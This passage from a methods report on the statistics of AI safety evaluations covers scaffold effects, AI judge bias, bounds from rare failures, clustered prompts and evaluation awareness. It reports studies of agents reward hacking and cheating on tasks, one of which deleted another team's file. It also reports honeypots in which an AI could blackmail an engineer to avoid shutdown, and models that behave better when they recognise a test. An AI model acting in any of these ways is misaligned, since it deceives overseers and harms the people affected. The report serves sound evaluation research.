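Only four of the twelve changes pass. The critic's pooled result is small because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of a large loss on BBQ. Without TruthfulQA, the critic's average change would be about −3 points, outside the margin. The pooled finding of "no difference" therefore depends on how many questions of each kind it includes.

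The drop in accuracy on BBQ comes from questions that the accompanying passage answers. With the critic, accuracy on those questions fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly on questions that the passage doesn't answer, where the model should say that it can't tell.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the critic's instructions were responsible. Gringras built three chains that each made the same four calls to the model but differed in how insistently they told it to look for bias. The mildest chain serves as a placebo for the extra calls. It moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points on every model, whereas the most insistent chain lowered accuracy on all six, by 22 points for Mistral. But the mildest version was not inert everywhere. In the TruthfulQA version of the experiment, where the chains looked for misconceptions, it raised Llama's accuracy from 69 to 79 per cent, more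 than half of the gain from the most insistent version. (These results are descriptive, since Gringras did not run the statistical tests registered for them.)

Map-reduce changed a plainly relevant feature of the evaluation. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, but the sub-questions almost never included the answer options, so the model saw the options again only when it combined its answers. Gringras reran 200 questions on five models with the options included in every call. This recovered 91 per cent of the drop in score for Opus, 66 per cent for DeepSeek, 63 per cent for Mistral and 40 per cent for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama. Someone who deploys a model this way would still see the lower scores on these benchmarks, but would be wrong to conclude that the scaffold had made the model's values worse.

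Removing the answer options also changes scores. In a separate experiment with 220 questions and five models, the models scored 53.3 per cent on open-ended versions of the sycophancy questions and 33.7 per cent on multiple-choice versions. Open-ended scores were also higher by 4.8 points on BBQ and 5.7 on TruthfulQA, but lower by 9.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-5.2 resisted flattery best in multiple choice, with 57 per cent to Opus's 42, but Opus led by 75 to 60 when the questions were open-ended. Some of these differences may come from the grading, because a program extracted the letters of the multiple-choice answers while an AI judge graded the open-ended ones.

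### Changes that cancel out

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce hardly changed the pooled score, although Opus's score fell from 49 to 32 per cent and Llama's rose from 11 to 30 per cent. A developer deploying Opus could not see that drop from the pooled score.

Changes in individual answers can also cancel out within a benchmark. Gringras included 500 factual questions about AI as a control with no safety content. Map-reduce lowered the overall score on them by only 0.8 points, but 30.9 per cent of the individual answers switched between right and wrong. About 16 per cent must have gone from right to wrong and 15 per cent from wrong to right. Some of this switching may be ordinary variation between runs, which a second direct run would measure. The rest would be a clear failure of counterfactual invariance.

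Evaluators can avoid this problem by counting the switches in each direction as well as the net change. For a safety claim, they should also separately read the requests that switch from refusal to harmful help, because these may share a topic or type of wording that an attacker could exploit.

### Meaningful and meaningless changes

Some changes to a model's input should change its output. If a user writes "output BLUE", the model should output BLUE, but if those words appear on a web page the user wants summarised, it should summarise the page and ignore the command. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes tests of whether models make such distinctions, which depend on who gives a command or whether someone is only quoting it.

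The proposal, published in July 2026, matches each meaningful change with nuisance and placebo changes that should leave the correct answer alone. They might reword the request, rename the source or move the text. The quantity of interest is

selective effect = change in behaviour when the authority changes − average change under the irrelevant alterations

Two hypothetical models show why the effect of irrelevant changes should be subtracted from the effect of changing who makes the request. The first outputs BLUE in 95 per cent of runs when the user asks for it and in 15 per cent when the web page does, a difference of 80 points. Irrelevant changes move its rate by 10 points on average, which leaves 70. The second model's rates are 60 and 35 per cent, a difference of 25 points, but irrelevant changes move its rate by 22 points on average, which leaves only 3. Its apparent respect for the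 user's authority may just be a tendency to react to any change.

An earlier plan subtracted the largest irrelevant shift. Reynolds dropped this rule because the largest of several noisy estimates is too large on average. Reporting only the prompt category with the biggest fall has the same problem. Reynolds also dropped the plan's pass marks, such as requiring the lower end of the interval for the effect to exceed 20 points, because estimates that pass a high threshold tend to be exaggerated. A rise of 20 points and a fall of 20 points can cancel in an average, so the revised plan also calls for reporting the alterations that do the most harm.

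The paper has 16 draft test cases for this comparison, covering four conditions for each of four base cases, but no model outputs or results. A second proposed study, in which independent experts would relabel the pilot's outputs, has not been done either.

Reynolds ran a pilot with 18 prompts on three small open models. Of the 54 outputs, 36 succeeded fully, 11 succeeded partly and 7 failed. The models got both prompts in a pair right in 12 of 24 cases. But the prompts in each pair differed in the type of response required, for instance summarising a page or outputting a word, as well as in the feature under test. The pilot therefore can't isolate the effect of authority. It also included no changes to irrelevant features.

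The pilot led Reynolds to treat one item as possibly faulty. Its prompt told the model to follow "the previous instruction" after two conflicting instructions about colours. Reynolds had decided beforehand that the model should ask which one the user meant, but two models answered BLUE and one answered GREEN. Picking the most recent instruction is a defensible reading of the prompt, so the expected answer may be wrong. Reynolds left it unchanged because changing it after seeing the outputs would defeat the purpose of fixing it in advance.

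### Right once and right every time

Current models can be sensitive to small changes even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

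The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variations, they averaged 86 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

Part of that fall comes from requiring four right answers in a row instead of one. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5 per cent of the time, even if the wording makes no difference. To isolate the effect of the variations, an evaluator could compare four tries at one question with one try at each of four versions. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail easy questions in general.

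Occasional errors still matter for safety. If a model refuses a dangerous request 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent across wordings, someone who tries four wordings has about an 11.5 per cent chance of getting an answer.

### Judges that react to style

Changing the request usually changes the style of the answer too, which may affect the score. Gringras found an extreme case while testing commercial scaffolds. One scaffold produced long answers beginning with phrases like "I can determine that", and the scoring program mistook the pronoun "I" for the letter of an answer option. Another scaffold usually replied with a single letter. The gap between them on factual questions was 48 points, but it shrank to 15 after the scoring error was corrected. Without that correction, the full gap could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the scaffolds.

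Keyword scoring caused similar problems in measuring refusals. An earlier version of the scaffolding paper detected refusals by looking for typical phrases. When an AI judge graded the same responses, four of five exploratory findings changed. One apparent fall of 28.6 points disappeared, and another of 14.2 points became a rise of 3.6 points.

Since 2023, researchers have reported that AI judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from their own model. Reynolds cites a 2024 study in which fluent answers that broke the instructions misled AI judges. Reynolds also cites a 2026 experiment by Alloula and colleagues on whether judges follow the rules they receive. Judges given altered definitions of safety changed about 5 per cent of their verdicts, although following the new definitions would have required changing more than 15 per cent. Presenting the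 same rules as a neutral sorting task made the judges more than twice as responsive. The judges assessed the same content in both cases, so the framing must have affected their verdicts.

Agreement between judges offers only limited reassurance because two judges can share a preference. In the scaffolding study, Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.6 agreed on 94.7 per cent of the refusal verdicts they had in common. GPT-5.2 agreed much less with the recorded verdicts on 50 responses from the same benchmark, with a kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The check favoured longer responses, so length may have contributed, but a sample of 50 is too small to show that.

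Evaluators can test the judge more directly by using stored answers instead of running the model. They rewrite the answers to be longer, more apologetic or more neatly formatted without changing the content, then send both versions to the judge. If a harmful answer is labelled "safe" only after an apology is added to the start, the judge is at fault. People should check that the rewriting preserved the content, because a longer version can easily add a useful detail or a warning.

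In a related experiment, Reynolds kept the pilot's 54 outputs fixed and changed the judge and the information it was shown. The best judge's agreement with the author's verdicts on policy compliance fell from 92.6 to 75.9 per cent when it was not shown the expected answer. After adjusting for noise in the comparison, Reynolds estimates the drop at 9.7 points, with an interval that includes zero. Even when shown the expected answer, the same judge never used the label "partial success" for task success, although the author had given that label to 11 outputs. An evaluator who compared only agreement rates would have missed this and chosen that judge, because its agreement on task success was the highest.

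### Explaining a changed score

If the score moves by more than it does between repeated runs, the evaluator still has to find out why. The first check is to regrade the stored answers, because a fault in the judge can look like any other result and takes little effort to find. Next, people who haven't seen the results should decide whether the correct answer differs between the two versions, because an evaluator who decides this after seeing the scores will be tempted to call every inconvenient feature relevant. In the map-reduce experiment, anyone who read the sub-questions would have noticed that the options were missing.

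If an irrelevant change to the requests alters the result, while the judge is sound and the correct answer is the same, the claim is fragile, though perhaps only one form of it. Suppose safety training lowers harmful help from 20 to 2.4 per cent on plain requests, and from 26 to 8.4 per cent when the requests include ticket numbers. Training still removes 17.6 points, so the claim about its effect holds. A claim that the trained model's rate is under 3 per cent does not, because the rate more than triples. If the figures with ticket numbers were 20 and 18 per cent, both claims would fail. The developer therefore needs to add the ticket numbers for both the untrained and the trained model, because rerunning only the trained model would not show whether the benefit of training had disappeared.

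A developer whose claim fails can narrow it, for instance to use without a scaffold. This is reasonable if customers will use the model that way and the developer can enforce the limit, but the narrower claim does not help a company that plans to build a scaffold.

### What an unchanged score covers

An evaluator who tries 20 layouts and finds no problem can draw conclusions about other layouts only if they drew the 20 at random from a defined collection. If a fraction q of the collection causes problems, and the evaluation always reveals them, the chance of seeing none in 20 draws is (1 − q)²⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when q is about 14 per cent, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that less than 14 per cent of the collection causes problems. Showing with the same confidence that the fraction is below 1 per cent would take about 300 layouts. The calculation doesn't apply to layouts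 that a developer picked by hand, however many there are.

A steady score near the bottom of the scale is weak evidence of stability, because it had little room to fall. Llama resisted the user's opinion in only 11 per cent of direct answers to the sycophancy questions, so no scaffold could have lowered its score by more than 11 points. A steady score from a small sample is also weak evidence, unless it passes an equivalence test with a sensible margin.

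The variations may also leave the relevant feature unchanged. Even if requests are reworded and presented in 20 layouts, the model may still classify them all as tests. Its behaviour could then be the same across these variations but different in real use.

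## Random subsets, chosen subsets and rare failures

Dropping prompts at random changes an evaluation even less than rewording them does, because the model has already answered every prompt that remains. The data subset test at least gives the analyst the standard error in another form when failures are common, but it adds no information when there are none, because every subset will also have none.

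### Zero failures in 520 prompts

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public set, and gets no harmful answers. Every subset of those requests, such as a random 80 per cent (416 requests), will also have no harmful answers, so the subset test cannot fail, whatever the chatbot's true harm rate is. The usual formula for the standard error also gives zero. A report of "0 per cent, unchanged in every subset" therefore sounds far more certain than it should.

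The 520 clean answers do support an upper bound on the harm rate, by the same reasoning as for the 20 randomly drawn layouts. If the answers are independent and the true harm rate is p, the chance that all 520 are clean is (1 − p)⁵²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trials and gives 0.58 per cent. A chatbot that gives harmful help once in 1,000 requests would still give 520 clean answers 59 per cent of the time. To support a claim that the harm rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 clean answers.

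Dropping a fifth of the prompts weakens the evidence, since 416 clean answers only put the rate below 0.72 per cent. The subset test doesn't detect this because it compares the estimates, not the bounds.

If exactly one of the 520 answers is harmful, four subsets in five will include it and give a rate of 0.24 per cent. The others will leave it out and give a rate of zero.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every harmful answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in records of agents at work, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. If the developer's grader misses half of all harmful answers, the upper bound doubles to about 1.1 per cent.

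### How far a clean sheet should change someone's mind

In a *red-team* evaluation, testers try to make a model do harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change the odds between two possible harm rates, a higher one, pᵤ, and a lower one, pₛ. After n independent trials without a failure, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

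Λ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, Λ is 0.77. A regulator who had thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the higher one at 44 per cent.

The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to multiply the odds by some smaller factor τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / (pᵤ − pₛ)

Kaur calculates this for several harm rates, comparing each with a rate half as high. The second row of the table uses a different standard, which requires that a model with the stated harm rate have less than a 5 per cent chance of showing no harm in the test.

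| What a clean sheet should achieve | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last row would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

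Kaur argues from these figures that safety benchmarks are more useful than some critics believe. Seven of the eight test suites Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts, enough to meet the second standard at a harm rate of 1 per cent. Even one harmful answer in 520 favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven, because a model that fails 1 per cent of the time should produce about five.

The suites are much weaker on rare harms. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so none meets the second standard at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. Kaur also derives the lowest harm rate at which a benchmark of a given size can meet a given standard. Finding no harms in 100,000 prompts can halve the odds only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

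This boundary does not depend heavily on the lower rate, since replacing that rate with zero would only move the boundary to about one in 144,000. The limit of 100,000 prompts is a judgement about cost, and testing a million would lower the boundary tenfold. A stricter grader that counted borderline answers as harmful could also bring a category above the boundary, but the developer would then be measuring a broader kind of harm.

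Claims about effects on rare harms need even more data. The developer would need about 3,700 prompts with a safeguard and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the safeguard halved a 1 per cent harm rate.

### Prompts that fail together

All of these calculations assume independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many versions of a few scenarios, and versions of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

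Statisticians measure this with the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, which is 0 if versions of a scenario are no more alike than any other prompts, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With m versions of each scenario, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If m is 10 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and suggests a model in which the failure rate varies between scenarios. For 52 scenarios with ten versions each, such a model raises the upper bound when no failures are observed from 0.57 to about 0.8 per cent. If ρ is 1, the developer effectively has only 52 trials, and the bound is 5.6 per cent.

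When there are some failures, the developer can find the right margin of error by resampling whole scenarios with all their versions. Suppose 20 of the 520 answers are harmful, and all 20 come from two scenarios with ten versions each. The measured rate is 3.8 per cent. Its standard error is 0.8 percentage points if the prompts are treated as independent, but 2.7 points if the 52 scenarios are the units.

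If a test finds no failures, resampling by scenario doesn't help, because every resample also has zero failures. The data also contain no information about ρ, so the developer has to take a value from elsewhere, perhaps from an older model that failed on some of the same scenarios, or report the bound for several values.

It isn't always obvious what counts as one trial. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because they form a single attack. Kaur also discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gives results for 328 prompts with five responses to each. For four prompts, at least one response was judged worse than a refusal. The number of bad responses could be from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, so a reader can't tell how often a user would have received one.

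Agents that work together can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, which means cheating to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those that had seen an empty record.

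One early cheat could therefore decide the result for a large part of a network. To estimate how much the cheating rate varies, an evaluator should run several separate networks and resample those, because 256 agents in one network amount to far fewer than 256 independent trials.

### Twenty-five scenarios

The number of scenarios matters for Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. One test measures the share of runs in which agents cheat at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

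OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score, 0.8 per cent. An agent could get this score by cheating one time in five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 4.1 per cent, which could come almost entirely from one scenario in which it always cheats. If so, about a fifth of random subsets of 20 scenarios would omit that scenario and give a score near zero.

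Faisal reports an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5's cheating rate. If all the cheating came from one scenario, resampling whole scenarios would give an interval from zero to about 12 per cent. So either the cheating is spread over several scenarios, or the published interval covers only the variation between repeated runs of the same 25 scenarios. If it covers only that variation, it is fine for predicting what would happen if Gray Swan ran its test again, but too narrow for predicting how often the agent would cheat in other situations.

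Running each scenario 500 times would not solve this. It would show very precisely how often Opus 5.5 cheats in those 25 scenarios, but not how often it cheats in others.

This problem does not affect the larger differences between models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 62.8 per cent, so it must cheat in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, and no reasonable resampling would put it ahead of Opus 5.5. For closer pairs, an analyst should draw the same scenarios for both models each time and look at the difference in their scores, because some scenarios lead to more cheating than others whichever model is tested.

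Readers can do part of this themselves. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes the results by model and by environment under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so readers can leave out one environment at a time and see whether the ranking changes. But Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so readers can't regroup the scenarios by wording or check whether two of them are nearly the same.

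Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8 per cent of them. Only 1,179 people succeeded at all, with an average of 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but skill and a good method probably account for much of the difference. The margin of error on the 2.8 per cent should therefore be calculated by resampling people, since treating the 5.7 million attempts as independent would make it much too small.

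### A handful of votes

Sometimes a few data points decide a result, and analysts can search for them directly. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, did this for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking by giving each model i a score θᵢ, chosen so that the chance of model i beating model j is:

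1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Because trying every possible set of votes to drop would take far too long, Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They then drop the most influential votes and recalculate the ranking exactly, so any change they report is real, though the search may miss others.

Dropping 2 of 57,477 votes changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those two votes, the version originally in second place had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

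The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because the two leaders must have been almost tied. A random 80 per cent subset would probably have swapped them nearly half the time, so the ordinary subset test would have shown that this ranking was fragile, provided the analyst checked the ranking in each repeat. Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards that had a single clear leader even after allowing for the margins of error, but where dropping a small fraction of the votes removed that lead.

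MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much steadier. Changing the leader required dropping 92 of its 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and judges explain this. The gap between the top two models also matters, and MT-bench compared only six models.

This type of search needs careful interpretation when failures are rare. Suppose an old chatbot gives 9 harmful answers to 5,000 requests and a new one gives none. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, with a p-value of about 0.004, and random subsets will nearly always show it. But dropping the nine failures, less than 0.1 per cent of the data, removes the difference, and dropping just four raises the p-value to 0.06.

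The result can still be sound. Nearly all the information about a rare harm is in the few cases where it happened, so those cases will always be influential. The search is useful because it shows the evaluator which answers to read. If four of the nine are grading errors, the claimed improvement is in doubt. If all nine were graded correctly, the evaluator should keep them, however untypical they look, because a developer who removes untypical failures can make almost any safety result look free of failures.

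### Subsets chosen for a reason

A random subset has about the same mix of prompts as the full set, so it hides any weakness that the average hides. An evaluator can find more weaknesses by choosing subsets that differ in ways that might matter.

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 2,000 dangerous requests, 1,900 in English and 100 in Swahili. The chatbot gives harmful help on 4 of the English requests and 20 of the Swahili ones. The overall rate is 1.2 per cent, and the rates in random 80 per cent subsets are typically within about 0.1 percentage points of it. Splitting by language gives 0.2 per cent for English and 20 per cent for Swahili. For a company whose users mostly write in Swahili, the overall figure is far too low.

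Splitting results by type of harm can change which model looks safest. On Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra does better than Google's Gemini 4 Neon at refusing to help with chemical and biological weapons, and it cheats less. But Faisal reports that Google's newest models are among the strongest against *indirect prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

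Splitting results by model can also help. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but cheating rose in four models. The study's 1,518 runs amount to one per model, task and set of instructions, so a small rise in a single model could be chance. A company using one of those four models should still run its own test before relying on the instructions.

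Two other splits are useful for finding out whether a model has learned to handle a particular test:

- By prompt family. The developer keeps one style of attack, such as role-play or coded text, out of all safety training and then compares the results on that style with the rest.
- By date. The developer compares prompts that were public before the model's training with prompts written afterwards. A model that does much better on the older ones may have seen them.

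An evaluator can also separate the prompts that the model recognised as tests from those it didn't, but this requires a way to tell them apart.

Small subsets support only weak claims. If the developer divides 520 clean answers into 13 types of harm with 40 prompts each, the upper bound on the failure rate for any one type is 7.2 per cent. Some subsets will differ by chance, so the developer should choose the main splits before seeing the results and retest any surprising difference with new prompts.

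People sometimes choose subsets for convenience, which can hide problems. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, has a Chinese subset of 2,100 questions. Kaur notes that this subset excludes questions with highly sensitive keywords so that the rest can get through commercial filters. A good score on it is weak evidence of how a model would do on the excluded questions, which may well have been harder.

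A subset of a benchmark can't include anything the benchmark leaves out. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the messages. The difference isn't necessarily a fault, since most real messages are harmless and the benchmarks are meant to imitate attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

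### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), shows how misleading a steady score can be. In 2025 Anthropic published a test that puts models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. These scenarios are called *honeypots* because they tempt the model to misbehave. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured how often each copy misbehaved, averaged over three honeypots about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

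They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which the assistant resisted temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved results on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

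Another dataset contained conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. It reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots just as much, with about 1/28 as much data. The model trained on it also did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour.

The data subset test could not have distinguished these two models. Both scored about 1 per cent on the honeypots, so both would have scored about 1 per cent on a random 80 per cent of the runs. The first model's weakness lay in situations that the honeypots didn't cover, and dropping runs could not add those situations.

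Most of the chosen subsets would probably not have revealed it either. Splitting the results into blackmail, sabotage and framing would not have helped much, because the training dilemmas had the same structure as all three. A split by date would have been falsely reassuring. Anthropic pretrained Sonnet 4 before publishing the test, so the model could not have learned the scenarios from the published version, but the researchers later trained it on close imitations of them.

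Changing the AI's name in one of the sabotage scenarios revealed more. Before any of this extra training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in that scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model's safety training was partly tied to the character of Claude. An evaluator who used only the name Claude would have underestimated the misbehavior, and random subsets of those runs would have repeated the underestimate.

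To find out whether an improvement is general, developers need a second test that differs from the training data in more than its details. They also have to avoid using it to choose between training methods, because a method picked for its score on a test tends to look better there than elsewhere. Even then, the test covers only some of the situations a model might encounter. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 per cent on the honeypots, and Kutasov and colleagues describe this as "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

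## Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

A test that covers the right situations can still give misleading results if the model can distinguish it from real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, whether or not it then behaves differently. The term implies nothing about consciousness. A model has some evaluation awareness if its processing detects a consistent difference between benchmark prompts and customers' messages.

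### What the 2.4 per cent could hide

The developer's chatbot gave harmful help on 20 per cent of dangerous prompts before safety training and 2.4 per cent afterwards. Suppose this time that the developer divided the prompts into two batches at random, so the batches are equally difficult. Suppose also that the chatbot without safety training complies with 20 per cent of dangerous requests wherever they come from.

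The trained chatbot complies with 1 per cent of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 15 per cent otherwise. It recognises 90 per cent of the test prompts, and mistakes 5 per cent of real requests for tests. Its harm rates are then:

test: 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 15% = 2.4%

deployment: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 15% = 14.3%

For real users, training lowers harmful compliance by 5.7 points, about a third of the 17.6 that the developer reports.

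All three refutation tests pass with the same results as before, because they use the same 2,000 verdicts. Even in a random subset, the chatbot recognises about nine-tenths of the prompts. Running the untrained chatbot on both batches would have exposed an easier second batch, but it doesn't reveal this problem, because the untrained chatbot complies with about 20 per cent of the prompts in each.

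### Why adjustment does not help

Recognition is what statisticians call an *effect modifier*, a variable that changes the size of an effect. Training lowers harm by 19 percentage points on requests that the trained chatbot takes for tests (from 20 to 1 per cent) and by 5 points on the rest. Recognition is not a confounder in the usual sense, because it had no influence on which version of the chatbot received training.

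The measured 17.6 points and the real benefit of 5.7 points are both averages of 19 and 5, weighted by the mix of prompts in the test and in deployment respectively. So 17.6 is a correct estimate of the average effect of training on test prompts, and the refutation tests find no error because they are checks on that estimate. The developer's mistake is to apply it to deployment, where the mix is different.

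Suppose the developer could label every prompt by whether the trained chatbot recognises it as a test, and added the label to the list of confounders. The chatbot recognises 90 per cent of the prompts in each batch, so δ, the difference between the batches' average labels, is zero and the estimate stays at 17.6.

The labels are useful for a different calculation, which reweights the test results to match deployment:

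deployed harm = Σ P(r in deployment) × (harm rate in the test for prompts of type r)

The sum is over the two types, recognised and unrecognised. Equivalently, we can weight each test prompt by P(r in deployment) / P(r in the test), which is 1/18 for recognised prompts and 9.5 for unrecognised ones. Of the 24 harmful answers, about 9 came from the 900 recognised prompts and 15 from the 100 unrecognised ones. After weighting, these count as 0.5 and 142.5, for a total of 143 per 1,000 prompts, which is the correct rate of 14.3 per cent.

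The corrected figure is much less precise because it depends almost entirely on 100 prompts. Its standard error is 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 points for the original figure of 2.4 per cent. The formula also assumes that the model is as likely to give harmful help in response to unrecognised test prompts as to unrecognised real requests. That assumption fails if the real requests are more skilfully written.

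Wrong labels do more damage. Suppose the developer counts a prompt as recognised only when the chatbot mentions a test in its written reasoning, and the chatbot does this for half of the prompts it recognises. The "unrecognised" group then contains 450 recognised prompts, which lower its harm rate from 15 to 3.5 per cent. The reweighted estimate for deployment is also 3.5 per cent, so the developer recovers very little of the hidden harm despite using the right formula.

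### Bounds from two recognition rates

The developer may know how often the chatbot recognises each kind of request without being able to label individual prompts. Let a be the harm rate when it recognises a test and b the rate when it doesn't. The test result requires 0.90a + 0.10b = 2.4%, so b = 24% − 9a. Putting this into the formula for deployment gives:

deployed harm = 0.05a + 0.95b = 22.8% − 8.5a

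The value of a can be anywhere from zero to 2.67 per cent, since b would be negative beyond that. Deployed harm can therefore be anywhere from 0.13 to 22.8 per cent. The upper limit is higher than the untrained chatbot's 20 per cent, so the developer can't rule out that training made the chatbot more harmful to real users.

Near the lower limit, the chatbot would have to misbehave only when it recognised a test. If the developer can justify assuming that recognising a test never increases harm, the range shrinks to 2.4–22.8 per cent.

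Making the test harder to recognise lowers the upper limit considerably. Each row below assumes a measured harm rate of 2.4 per cent and a 5 per cent recognition rate in deployment.

| Test prompts recognised | Highest possible harm rate in deployment |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6% |
| 75% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 22.8% |
| 95% | 45.6% |
| 98% | 95.0% |

Testing more prompts would not narrow these ranges, because they already ignore sampling error. A chatbot that recognised 98 per cent of a million test prompts as tests could still comply with almost every dangerous request from real users.

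### What 37 open models did

The example assumes that the chatbot recognises tests and that recognising them changes its behaviour. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined these assumptions separately in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, using eight experiments on 37 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from seven families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

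To measure detection, the team had each model classify 500 chat transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. The score is the *AUROC*, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size went with a rise of about 0.07. Letting models reason before answering made no reliable difference.

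Much of this ability depended on the prompts' format. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts that varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both close to chance, which shows that these two models had been classifying prompts by their layout.

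That may not reassure the developer, because a model that reacts only to layout can still behave differently on real benchmarks and customers' messages if the two are laid out differently.

The evidence that behaviour changes is mixed. One experiment gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as either real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5 per cent for real tasks to 10.7 per cent for hypothetical ones, but ambiguous answers made up nearly all the difference. Compliance barely changed, from 11.2 to 11.4 per cent, so the fall in refusals did not bring a comparable rise in harmful help. The experiment also varied whether a task was presented as hypothetical, which is different from whether it was presented as a test.

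In a broader experiment, the team gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, in five framings. They used an AI judge and, separately, a keyword search to estimate how often the models complied.

| Framing | Compliance, AI judge | Compliance, keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% | 17.4% |
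| Academic standard | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Structured deception | 18.1% | 19.6% |

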